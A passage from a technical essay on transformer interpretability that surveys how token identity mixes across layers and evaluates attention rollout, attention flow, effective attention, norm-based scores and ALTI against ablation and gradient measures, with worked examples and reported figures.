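Brunner and colleagues had already tried in 2019 to measure how large the shares are. They ran BERT-base on 408 examples from a corpus of paraphrases, 21,723 tokens in total, and asked how much each input token contributed to each hidden state. Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, uses gradients. In the notation used so far, the contribution of token $i$ to the state at position $j$ after layer $l$ is

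$$c_{ij}^l = \frac{\left\lVert \partial x_j^l / \partial x_i^0 \right\rVert}{\sum_k \left\lVert \partial x_j^l / \partial x_k^0 \right\rVert}$$

where $x_i^0$ is the input embedding at position $i$. The derivative describes how each component of the hidden state would respond to a tiny change in each component of the embedding, and the norm condenses all these responses into one number. Dividing by the sum over all tokens $k$ turns the numbers into shares that add up to 1.

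| After layer | Median contribution of the position's own token | Positions where another token contributed more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After a single layer, more than two thirds of the typical hidden state's sensitivity was to other tokens. Most of the mixing was local. Immediate neighbours contributed more than any other tokens at every depth, although the share from tokens more than ten positions away grew in the deeper layers. The marker that BERT places at the start of each text was an exception, and drew mainly on tokens around the boundary between the two sentences of an example. BERT's training had included judging whether one sentence follows another, which it does from this marker's final state.

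Brunner and colleagues also asked whether one can still tell which token a hidden state started from, which they call token identifiability. For each layer, they trained a linear map to turn hidden states back into input embeddings, then looked up the closest embedding in the same text. Even after the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. Without a trained map, picking the embedding closest to the hidden state worked well up to layer 4 and got steadily worse after that. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) describes a similar decline, in which states from layer 8 onwards no longer correspond clearly to their embeddings.

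The 93% comes from a fairly easy task, because the map only had to pick out a token from the 26 to 92 in the same text, not from BERT's whole vocabulary. The input embeddings also include the position vector, so the map could sometimes succeed by recognising the position instead of the word. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this affected the result much, because earlier work had found that BERT discards much of the position information after layer 3.

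A contribution of 10.7% is compatible with a recovery rate of 93%. An example contained over 50 tokens on average, so an equal split would give each token less than 2%, and the position's own token typically contributed more than five times that. Recovery also doesn't require the largest share. Suppose that one half of a hidden state holds a faint copy of the original embedding, and the other half holds large contributions from other tokens. A linear map can ignore the second half, amplify the first and identify the token every time. Something like this must happen in BERT's last layer, where another token contributed most at 30% of positions but the map failed at only 7%. So at roughly a quarter of positions, the original token was recoverable even though another token contributed more.

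The label on a column of an attention map therefore usually correctly identifies the token that entered at that position, but it leaves out most of what the hidden state is sensitive to. A later head's value matrix is also a linear map, so it could extract either the original token, as the trained map did, or the context.

### What the gradients leave open

Hidden Token Attribution also has limits. The gradient passes through both the attention weights and the values, so a token's score reflects both the content it supplies and its role in directing attention to other tokens. The norm includes changes in every direction of the hidden state, even directions that no later head reads. The gradient describes the response to tiny changes, which can differ greatly from the response to changing a whole token.

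Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, found a large gap of this kind using a different gradient, that of the prediction error with respect to a hidden state. For ten models, Bell identified the 128 directions in a middle-layer state to which the error was most sensitive. In Mistral-7B, deleting these directions changed the distribution over next tokens by only 0.06 nats (a unit for the difference between two distributions), while keeping them and deleting all the others changed it by several nats. In GPT-2 models, deleting the sensitive directions did more damage than deleting the others. The precise figures are uncertain because Bell estimated the directions in the largest models from only 200 examples, and the results were unstable when checked on separate halves of the sample. Still, sensitivity to small changes can't be assumed to measure how much a model depends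 on something.

I would therefore treat the 10.7% as a rough figure.

 

The finding of strong mixing is more secure, because it doesn't depend on the exact size of the shares.

### Three practices that assume a token keeps its place

Brunner and colleagues listed three research practices that rely on a hidden state still representing the token that entered at its position, usually without saying so:

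- drawing attention maps as if the weights connected individual words;
- adding up the attention that a position receives across layers or heads, although the position may hold a different mixture in each layer;
- training classifiers to find properties of a word in its hidden state, without checking how much of the word is still there.

Their results partly support these practices, since most tokens remained identifiable, but they suggested that some earlier conclusions based on attention should be re-examined.

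Abdelhalim and colleagues found that attention maps still appear to reflect linguistic structure when the embeddings are shuffled, which is relevant to the first practice. This may be because many heads attend by position, for instance to the previous token, and grammatical relations often connect words at typical distances.

Abdelhalim and colleagues also report that hidden states became substantially less similar to the original embeddings by the middle of the network. They give no figures for this either, and they don't name the models or say what makes a map look linguistic. Their experiments on embeddings, by contrast, come with full tables. A fall in similarity doesn't establish that a token's identity is lost. Brunner and colleagues' simple lookup failed increasingly often with depth, but a trained map still recovered nearly every token.

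### Words made of several tokens

BERT's figures may not carry over to autoregressive models, because what a model retains about a token depends on what it is trained to predict. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) compared transformers trained on translation, next-word prediction and filling in masked words. The hidden states of "is", "are", "was" and "were" became mixed together across the layers of the translation and next-word models, but stayed distinguishable in the model that filled in masked words, as BERT does. An autoregressive model is trained to predict the next token, so it has less need to preserve the current one.

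In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that hidden states lose information about tokens especially sharply in words that consist of several tokens, such as "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". They trained linear decoders on the hidden states of every layer to predict the current token, the three before it and the one after it, choosing from the model's whole vocabulary. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually with depth. On the last token of multi-token words and names, it dropped steeply in the early layers. The effect was much weaker on first and middle tokens, so it is unlikely that the decoders had simply seen too few such words. Llama-3-8b behaved similarly.

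Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole word. If so, a weight on "astern" in a middle layer gives access to something like the meaning of "northeastern", even though the column is labeled with a fragment that has no meaning of its own. They call this effect "erasure", but by the injectivity theorem the information can't be entirely gone; a linear decoder can no longer read it. Erasure is also not a reliable sign of a word. When they used it to search Wikipedia articles for word-like units, 44.9% of the sequences they found with Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% for Llama-3-8b.

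Attention weights from the later layers alone give a misleading picture of this process. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) measured how strongly the second piece of a two-token word attends to the first. The weight peaked in layers 2 and 3 and then fell by up to about 90%, likely because the state at the second piece already contained the relevant information from the first. For single-token words, attention to the preceding token had a lower early peak but was higher in later layers. An attention map from a later layer would show the first piece of a two-token word as nearly irrelevant, although the state at the second piece includes its information.

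*TIDE* (2026) treats the loss of token identity as a flaw in transformer design. Standard models supply a token's identity only once, at the embedding layer, and rely on the residual connection to carry it forward. *TIDE* proposes making it directly available at every layer.

### How an earlier text fades

A hidden state has a fixed size, however long the text before it. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of hidden states in Llama 3.2-1B (roughly the number of bits needed to describe them) at positions from the 1st to the 1,024th token. Entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. In deeper layers, it levelled off after more tokens and at a higher value. This suggests that each layer has a limited capacity, and that new information partly displaces old. The finding doesn't contradict the injectivity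 theorem, because the theorem includes differences far too small to show up in such an estimate.

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured how a prompt's influence fades. Xiang ran Pythia and Qwen2.5 models on two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and compared the hidden states along that text. Any difference between the two runs must come from the prompt, so the comparison measures total influence. The difference shrank approximately as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt. Beyond the first layers, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. With $\alpha = 0.65$, the difference at the 1,024th token is about a fifteenth of the difference at the 16th.

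Training makes a prompt's influence fade faster. In untrained Qwen2.5, a linear decoder could still detect a one-character change to the prompt 512 tokens later, but in the trained model it could not. The size of the change had little effect on how fast it faded. In Pythia-160m, the difference between two unrelated sentences faded about as quickly as the difference caused by replacing one word.

Xiang then split attention's contribution to the difference into a direct part, which comes from the prompt's own positions, and a relayed part, which comes from later positions that had already absorbed information from the prompt. This split is close to the distinction between direct and indirect influence. The table gives the relayed share in Pythia-160m about 1,000 tokens after the prompt.

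| After layer | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 73% | 41% |
| 3 | 87% | 50% |
| 6 | 95% | 56% |
| 11 | 97% | 53% |

From layer 3 onwards, about half of what remained of the prompt in the trained model had arrived through other positions. These percentages are rough. In the trained model, the direct and relayed parts point in partly opposite directions and partly cancel, so Xiang considers only their sum reliable. Also, the weights in a row add up to 1, so any weight that moves away from the prompt goes to later positions and counts as relayed, even if those positions hold nothing from the prompt. This probably explains the 2% to 3% in layer 1, where no relay is possible yet.

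Xiang also checked whether attention from later positions to the prompt predicts how fast the prompt's influence fades. It predicted this only during a short period early in training. Before that period, the weights did not capture relayed influence, which made up most of the total. After it, the weights were mostly on attention sinks, which are positions, such as the first token, that receive a lot of attention but in this case passed on nothing specific to the prompt.

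## Attention multiplied through the layers and compared with ablation

When information reaches a position through other positions, each layer's attention map shows only one step of the route. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to join the steps, called attention rollout and attention flow. Both use only the attention weights to estimate how much information from each input token reaches a later position. Abnar and Zuidema tested both with ablation, which means removing or blanking out part of the input and measuring how the output changes.

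### Computing rollout and flow

Rollout has three steps.

1. In each layer $l$, average the attention maps of all heads into a single map $\bar P_l$.
2. Average this map with the identity matrix, $\tilde P_l = \tfrac12 \bar P_l + \tfrac12 I$. The identity matrix represents the residual connection.
3. Multiply the results, $R = \tilde P_L \cdots \tilde P_2 \tilde P_1$.

The factor of one half comes from writing a layer as $X + \bar P X = (I + \bar P)X$. Each row of $I + \bar P$ sums to 2, so halving it turns the entries back into shares. In rollout, the entry of $R$ for C and A is then a sum over every path from token A to position C, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

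Flow starts from the same adjusted maps but treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and paths that run through the same pipe share its capacity. A standard maximum-flow algorithm finds the largest amount that could pass between a token and the position of interest, and this amount is the token's score. Flow is much slower to compute than rollout. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computing time by about 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout.

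In the three-token example, the adjusted maps are

$$\tilde P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{row C of } \tilde P_2 = (0.025,\; 0.45,\; 0.525)$$

Two paths lead from A to C, one through A's own position and one through B. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products, which gives $0.025 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 0.4 = 0.205$. Flow takes the smallest weight on each path and adds those, which gives $0.025 + 0.4 = 0.425$.

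| Score at position C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-2 attention map | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Rollout | 0.205 | 0.27 | 0.525 |
| Flow | 0.425 | 0.45 | 0.525 |

The flow scores add up to 1.4 because the algorithm calculates each token's flow separately and lets each use the full capacity of 0.45 between B's position and C. The scores are upper limits on what could have arrived, so they can't be read as shares.

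Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that flows do divide a total fairly because they are Shapley values. A Shapley value is the average amount that a player adds to a game's payoff, over all orders in which the players could join. Here the players are the tokens and the payoff is the total flow. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) rejects the claim because a maximum flow can often be divided among the tokens in more than one way. In the example, if all three tokens send their flow at once, the total arriving at C is 1, and A's part can be anything from 0.025 to 0.425, depending on which tokens use the route through B's position. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) defines the payoff as the sum of the separately calculated flows, which makes each token's flow its Shapley value almost by definition. In both versions the payoff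 is flow through the attention maps, so neither result is about the model's output.

### When rollout is exact

Rollout gives the right answer in the example. The residual connection keeps $2\mathbf{c}$ at position C and the layer-2 head adds $0.82\mathbf{a} + 1.08\mathbf{b} + 0.10\mathbf{c}$, so the final state is

$$0.82\mathbf{a} + 1.08\mathbf{b} + 2.10\mathbf{c}$$

Dividing by 4, the sum of the coefficients, gives 0.205, 0.27 and 0.525. The match is exact because both value-output maps are the identity, so the two layers compute $(I + P_2)(I + P_1)X_0$, which is four times the rollout matrix applied to the embeddings.

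With other value-output maps, rollout no longer matches ablation. In the version of the example where each hidden state has two halves, A's share of C's final state is $0.05/3$, or 1.7%, if the layer-2 head picks up only the original embeddings, and $0.77/3$, or 25.7%, if it picks up only what layer 1 added. Rollout gives 20.5% in both cases because the attention maps are the same. Rollout also can't give a negative score, so it would not show that a head removes A's content from the state.

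Averaging the heads introduces a similar error, because a head that passes on almost nothing counts as much as one that supplies most of the layer's output. Abnar and Zuidema describe a variant that keeps one head's map separate in the layer of interest, but it still averages the heads in all layers below.

### The 2020 experiment

Abnar and Zuidema trained a model with six layers of eight heads each to choose between singular and plural verbs, and it was right 96% of the time. They added a marker to each sentence, and the classifier based its answer on the marker's final hidden state, so the marker's row of the attention map is the one that matters.

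For each of 2,000 test sentences, they replaced one token at a time with a placeholder for unknown words and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings of the tokens are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
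|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

These are averages, and the results varied a lot from sentence to sentence. The spread, presumably a standard deviation, was between 0.27 and 0.52 for raw attention and between 0.22 and 0.29 for the other two. In layer 4, raw attention averaged −0.09 with a spread of 0.52, so its ranking must have been fairly good for some sentences and nearly reversed for others.

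Layer 1 is the exception for raw attention because its value vectors come straight from the input tokens, before any mixing. In layer 2, the correlation drops from 0.69 to 0.10. Besides mixing, nearly equal weights may also lower the correlation in higher layers, because ranking them is largely arbitrary. In the sentences that Abnar and Zuidema plotted, the raw weights above layer 3 were almost uniform. They attribute this uniformity to mixing, since a head tends to give similar weights to hidden states that all contain similar information.

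The layer-1 column also shows a flaw in the comparison. Rollout in layer 1 only averages the raw map with the identity matrix, yet it scores 0.32 where the raw map scores 0.69. Averaging halves every weight in the marker's row and then adds 0.5 to the marker's own entry. The other tokens stay in the same order, so the whole drop must come from the marker moving up the ranking. In a ranking of 15 tokens, moving one token from its correct place at the bottom to the top lowers the correlation by 0.375, which is enough to explain the drop.

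This makes rollout's rise from 0.32 to 0.71 less impressive than it looks. The marker's own entry shrinks as more layers are multiplied in, which would improve the score even if the ranking of the words never changed. Rollout at layer 6 also scores only slightly higher than the raw weights of layer 1 (0.71 against 0.69). The experiment is good evidence that rollout ranks tokens better than the last layer's raw weights do, but not that multiplying six maps is better than using the first one alone.

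Abnar and Zuidema repeated the test with input gradients instead of blanking out. At layer 6, raw attention reached 0.46, rollout 0.54 and flow 0.61. Raw attention in layer 1 reached 0.53, so in this test flow does have an advantage over the first layer. They concluded that flow was the more reliable method, and that rollout's strict proportions did not make it more accurate because the underlying assumptions were so rough.

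The results did not carry over to a larger pretrained model. When DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified the sentiment of film reviews, no method reached a correlation of 0.15 with input gradients in any reported layer. At the last layer, raw attention scored 0.09, rollout 0.13 and flow 0.14. With only 100 sentences and spreads of about 0.2, those differences could easily be chance. The paper reports no blank-out test for this model, so it is unclear whether the low correlations come from the attention scores or the gradients.

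### The fixed half and the first token

Rollout gives the residual connection and attention equal weight in every layer, regardless of how much each contributes. In a 36-layer model, the part of a position's score that follows the residual connection through every layer is therefore $2^{-36}$, which is practically zero. But the vector that attention adds may be much shorter than the one already there, in which case the position keeps most of its content.

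Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested the fixed weight of one half on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They calculated a separate weight for each layer from the lengths of the residual vectors, the attention output and their sum. They then compared the resulting rollout with the effect of blanking out each position, averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens.

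The measure is the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length. It was 0.63 with the fixed half, 0.64 with no residual connection and 0.10 with the calculated weights. The blank-out profile and a profile based on gradients were 0.06 apart, so the calculated weights came close to the limit of what the test can distinguish. On texts of 2,048 tokens, measured against gradients, the fixed half did much worse than the calculated weights in most models, but nearly as well in a few.

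This is strong evidence against giving the residual connection a fixed weight of one half in deep autoregressive models, but the test covers only which positions in a text tend to have influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced the attention maps of individual texts with typical ones. For half of the models, these typical maps contained no information about the words, and for the other half they included the value vectors. So better weights for the residual connection may not make rollout better at finding the important word in a particular sentence.

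The fixed half does badly here because the score accumulates at the beginning of the text. Under a causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so any score that reaches it stays there. All other positions pass some of their score to earlier ones in every layer. Suppose a text has three tokens and every position divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. At the third position, rollout gives the first token 17% of the score after one layer, 32% after two and 94% after twelve, although the third position gives it only a third of its attention in each layer.

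*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives an exact formula for such uniform attention, which is roughly what a model has before training. The drift therefore results from the calculation itself and does not require a learned preference for early tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it also occurs with unequal weights. Without the residual connection, and if the model's weight matrices stay within certain bounds, the product of the maps converges on the first token exponentially fast as layers are added.

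Herasimchyk and colleagues extended the theorem to include the residual connection. The result depends on the weight given to attention in each layer, summed over infinitely many layers. If the sum is finite, some of the score stays on later tokens. With any fixed positive weight, including one half, the sum is infinite and all of the score ends up on the first token.

Attention sinks make the problem worse in trained models, because rollout counts all the attention weight they receive, even when they pass on little information. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both of their methods would favour early tokens in autoregressive models, and recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

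### Rows that become identical

Without a causal mask, the score does not necessarily collect at the first token, but multiplication still erases differences between the rows because each step replaces a row with a weighted average of other rows.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, a standard quantity from the theory of random processes. For a matrix $R$ with rows $r_i$, each adding up to 1, it is

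$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k} \sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

The coefficient is the largest amount of weight one would have to move to turn one row of the matrix into another. It is 1 if at least one pair of rows has no overlap and 0 if all rows are identical. The coefficient of a product of matrices is never larger than the product of their coefficients, so further layers can only reduce it or leave it the same.

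They proved that for a matrix with $d$ rows, the coefficient limits how far any row can be from the average row $v$:

$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j |R_{ij} - v_j| \;\le\; 2\,\frac{d-1}{d}\,\kappa(R)$$

When $\kappa$ is small, every row of $R$ is therefore close to $v$, so $R$ is close to a rank-one matrix with identical rows. Such a matrix can still show that some tokens score higher than others overall, but not that one position draws on a token more than another position does.

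Biccari and colleagues trained transformers to predict people's age from 72 blood measurements and similar variables, each with its own position. Accuracy hardly changed with depth, but the coefficient of the averaged rollout fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.047 with 5, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. In the 11-layer models, the rollout scores of any two positions therefore differed by less than 0.1% of the total weight.

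These values are close to 0.125, 0.031, 0.0005 and 0.000001, which is what halving once per layer would give. Rollout also produces this halving if all positions in a layer attend in the same way, because the rows then differ only in the part that comes from the identity matrix, and each multiplication halves that part. The speed of the contraction is therefore probably due more to the fixed weight of 0.5 that rollout gives the residual connection than to what the models learned. With a weight of 0.9, the same kind of attention would leave a coefficient of 0.12 after 20 layers.

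The pattern that remains in the common row $v$ is partly learned, since it was clearly uneven in trained models and almost uniform in untrained ones. On average, 50% to 78% of its six highest-ranked variables were also in the top six of a gradient-based importance score, but the rank correlation across all 72 variables was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues therefore treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads and reject its use as a causal explanation.

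Contraction is consistent with the correlation of 0.71 in the 2020 experiment. The experiment used only the marker's row and measured only which tokens mattered for the answer. A row shared by all positions can predict that well, even though it doesn't show whether token A influenced position C in particular.

A model's positions can remain distinct even when its rollout gives them nearly the same mixture. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) describes an example in DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image model whose positions represent patches of an image. Its rollout, averaged over 512 images, has a coefficient of 0.0022, so by the theorem above every patch should end up with nearly the same mixture. Yet other researchers use the model's patch states to outline objects and estimate the depth of each point in an image, which would be impossible if the patches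 had become interchangeable.

Averaging over images lowers the coefficient, but not by enough to explain the discrepancy, because an upper bound that Rola calculated for each image separately still averaged only 0.065. One or more of the parts that rollout leaves out or simplifies must keep the patches distinct. These are the value vectors, the feed-forward sublayers, normalisation and the weight of the residual connection, which DINOv2 learns separately for each component of the vector.

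In Rola's smallest example, two tokens each give all their attention to the other. Averaging the attention matrix with the identity makes both rows (0.5, 0.5), so the coefficient falls from 1 to 0 in one step. If the value-output map is the identity, both positions do hold the same hidden state, $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}$. But if the head writes to a separate half of the state, the first position holds $\mathbf{a}$ followed by $\mathbf{b}$ and the second holds $\mathbf{b}$ followed by $\mathbf{a}$. A later layer can then distinguish the two positions perfectly, even though their rollout rows are identical.

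In an autoregressive model, contraction and the drift to the first token are the same process. The first row of the rollout matrix is always $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, so if all rows become identical, they must all equal that row.

### Ablation as a yardstick

Tests on more recent models support rollout less than the 2020 experiment did. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) removed one sentence at a time from prompts containing a passage and a yes-or-no question, and measured how much this shifted the balance between the two answers. They also calculated rollout for five open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Rollout scores were very similar across models (median $r^2$ of 0.861, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), but one model's rollout explained almost none of the variation in another's ablation effects (median $r^2$ of 0.003). Rollout was also almost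 unrelated to the plain average of the attention weights, so the two can't both be good estimates of the same thing.

The 0.003 somewhat exaggerates the failure. Ablation effects agreed only moderately between open models, at 0.399, so even a score that matched one model's effects perfectly would have predicted another's imperfectly. Removing a sentence can also make "yes" more or less likely, so the effects can be positive or negative, while rollout is never negative and can at best track their size. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement between models' rollouts as a sign of accuracy. Some of that agreement probably comes from the causal mask, which pushes every model's rollout towards the same early tokens.

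A high correlation with ablation is evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an importance score matches what the model's computation depends on. The strength of that evidence depends on the ablation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that a score predict the effects of an intervention and that the intervention be valid, which for masking means that the model saw masked text during training. Most models did not, so a drop in the probability of the right answer may partly reflect the unfamiliar input.

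The filler used to blank out a token may not be neutral either, because even tokens without meaning can change the computation. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, inserted long rows of slashes before maths problems, and all six models they tested became slightly more accurate. One went from 7.8% to 12.3% on a set of competition problems. This isn't a direct test of blanking out, since they added tokens instead of replacing them.

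Blanking out one token at a time also underestimates tokens that duplicate each other. If two words both indicate that the verb is singular, the model can do without either one, so both look unimportant. The choice of measure can matter too. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), tests that remove tokens in proportion to their scores can put a method at a disadvantage just because its scores are spread differently, which changes how much text is removed. Rank correlation avoids this because it ignores the size of the scores, but the order of ten irrelevant words affects it more than the position of the one word that decides the answer.

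Ablating an input token, even perfectly, measures its total influence, including all routes through other positions. Ablation is therefore a suitable test for rollout and flow, which are meant to estimate total influence, but not for the claim that an attention weight shows direct influence. In the three-token example, the weight of 0.05 on A would look far too small compared with the ablation result, although it correctly reflects what arrived directly in layer 2.

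## Scores that include value vectors and the rest of the layer

Rollout and flow use the attention weights unchanged and differ only in how they combine them across layers. But a weight can misrepresent a token's influence even within a single layer, because it leaves out the value vector it multiplies. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several scores that include this vector and, over time, more of the rest of the layer.

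### Different weights, same output

If a head's value vectors have one component and the three tokens in a text have the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) give an output of 1. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give the same output, although the middle token's weight is now zero. The entries of the difference between the two sets, (0.25, −0.5, 0.25), add up to zero, and they still do after each is multiplied by its token's value. Adding a multiple of this difference changes the weights but not the output, so the middle token's weight could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

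Brunner and colleagues prove the general case by counting dimensions. One row of the attention map is a vector $a$ with $n$ entries, one per position. The value vectors form the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $V$, so the head's output is $aV$.

1. The rank of $V$ is at most $d$. If $n > d$, the vectors $z$ with $zV = 0$ therefore fill a space of at least $n - d$ dimensions, the left null space of $V$. For any such $z$, the weights $a + z$ give the same output as $a$.
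2. The new weights must still add up to 1, so the entries of $z$ must add up to 0. This condition removes at most one more dimension.
3. The new weights must not be negative. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough multiple of $z$ never pushes one below it.

In BERT-base, $d$ is 64, so a row of attention weights can change without affecting the output once there are at least 66 tokens. With 128 tokens, each row can change this way in at least 63 independent directions. If a row puts nearly all its weight on one position, these changes may have to be very small.

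The proof shows that other weights would give the same output, but not that the head could produce them. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out that the weights come from queries and keys, which also have only 64 components in a standard head. The matrix of scores before the softmax therefore has a rank of at most 64. They trained a one-layer classifier and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review in a sample of film reviews 66 to 128 tokens long. Every alternative would have required a score matrix of higher rank than the head could produce. They chose the alternatives at random, so there may be others that the head could produce. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggests but still not guaranteed to be unique.

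The non-uniqueness of attention weights can also be fixed. Bhardwaj and colleagues widened the value vectors to 512 components, which kept the weights unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. They found no general loss of accuracy on ten classification datasets.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect. Each row splits into a component inside the null space and a component perpendicular to it. They keep the second and call it effective attention:

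$$a^\perp = a - \mathrm{proj}_{\mathrm{LN}(V)}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{LN}(V)$ is the left null space. In the example above, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4). The token with value 0 gets nothing, and the third token gets twice as much as the second, even though the first set of raw weights had it the other way round.

These numbers add up to 0.6 instead of 1, and effective attention weights can also be negative. If the three values were −1, 1 and 2, the weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) would become (−0.125, 0.125, 0.25). *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) treats this as a serious defect, because the weights are no longer shares and are hard to interpret. Brunner and colleagues thought the signs might be informative. A more basic limit is that in BERT-base, texts of up to 64 tokens usually have no null space, so their effective attention is the same as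 their raw attention.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared standard and effective attention in BERT models trained for five language tasks. They sorted the attention maps by visual pattern with an image classifier. On a paraphrase task, 31.8% of standard attention maps had a purely vertical pattern, which mostly reflects attention to the separator token between sentences, compared with 13.0% of effective attention maps. The share with a block pattern, where the words of a sentence attend to each other, rose from 3.4% to 25.5%. The vertical pattern declined least on short sentences from film reviews, most of which probably have fewer than 64 tokens.

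Effective attention also gave less weight to punctuation, but it did not give less weight to the marker at the start of the text, although Brunner and colleagues had expected it to, based on a single example. Computing effective attention is slow because it requires a matrix decomposition for each of BERT-base's 144 heads.

### Adding the length of the value vector

A simpler correction multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, scored position $j$'s contribution to position $i$ as

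$$\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

where $b_V$ is a learned constant that many models add to the value. In BERT-base, on 992 passages from Wikipedia, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around its mean, so for most words this score doesn't differ greatly from the weight.

The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator token and −0.34 for the start marker, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT gives the separator large weights but short vectors, so the two largely cancel out. Rarer words also had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while the weights were almost unrelated to frequency.

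A year later, the same group extended the score to the residual connection and normalisation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, showed that normalisation splits exactly into one term per position. If $y = \sum_j y_j$ is the vector before normalisation, then

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

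where $m$ is the mean of a vector's components, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the whole sum's components, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift. The length of each term is that position's score.

They used these terms to calculate a mixing ratio. The numerator is the length of everything that comes from other positions, and the denominator is that length plus the length of what comes from the position itself. The table gives the average ratio in BERT-base.

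| What the measure includes | Mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% |
| Weights, with rollout's fixed half for the residual connection | 48.6% |
| Weights, value vectors and the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| All of these and normalisation | 18.8% |

A BERT layer keeps most of a position's content, although an attention map suggests that the layer replaces almost all of it. The ratio was 37% in the smallest BERT model and 15% in BERT-large, so each layer changes a position's content less in deeper models.

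The 18.8% is consistent with the strong mixing that Brunner and colleagues found. If each of 12 layers keeps 81.2%, only about 8% of the original content remains along the residual connection after the last layer, close to their median of 10.7%. The agreement is partly coincidence, because the two measures already differ widely after a single layer. One reason is that Hidden Token Attribution adds up the influence of each token separately, while the mixing ratio measures length after summing vectors from different positions, which can cancel each other.

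*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) raises the related objection that the residual connection preserves the position's hidden state, which from the second layer on already contains information from other tokens. A low mixing ratio therefore means that a layer adds little information from other positions, but the hidden state may already contain much of it from earlier layers.

### Adding its direction

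Length alone can't show whether two vectors reinforce or cancel each other. Three later scores address this in different ways.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced ALTI, which measures how close each position's vector lies to the sum. Let $y_i$ be the output at position $i$ after attention, the residual connection and normalisation, and let $T_{ij}$ be the part of it that comes from position $j$. The score is

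$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij} \rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ik} \rVert_1)}$$

$\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. Euclidean length squares the components first, so a few unusually large ones could dominate. ALTI then multiplies the score matrices across layers, as rollout does with attention maps.

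Value Zeroing, the method that *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes, is a small ablation inside one layer. It sets the value vectors of position $j$ to zero in every head, recomputes the layer's output at position $i$ and measures how far this output has turned:

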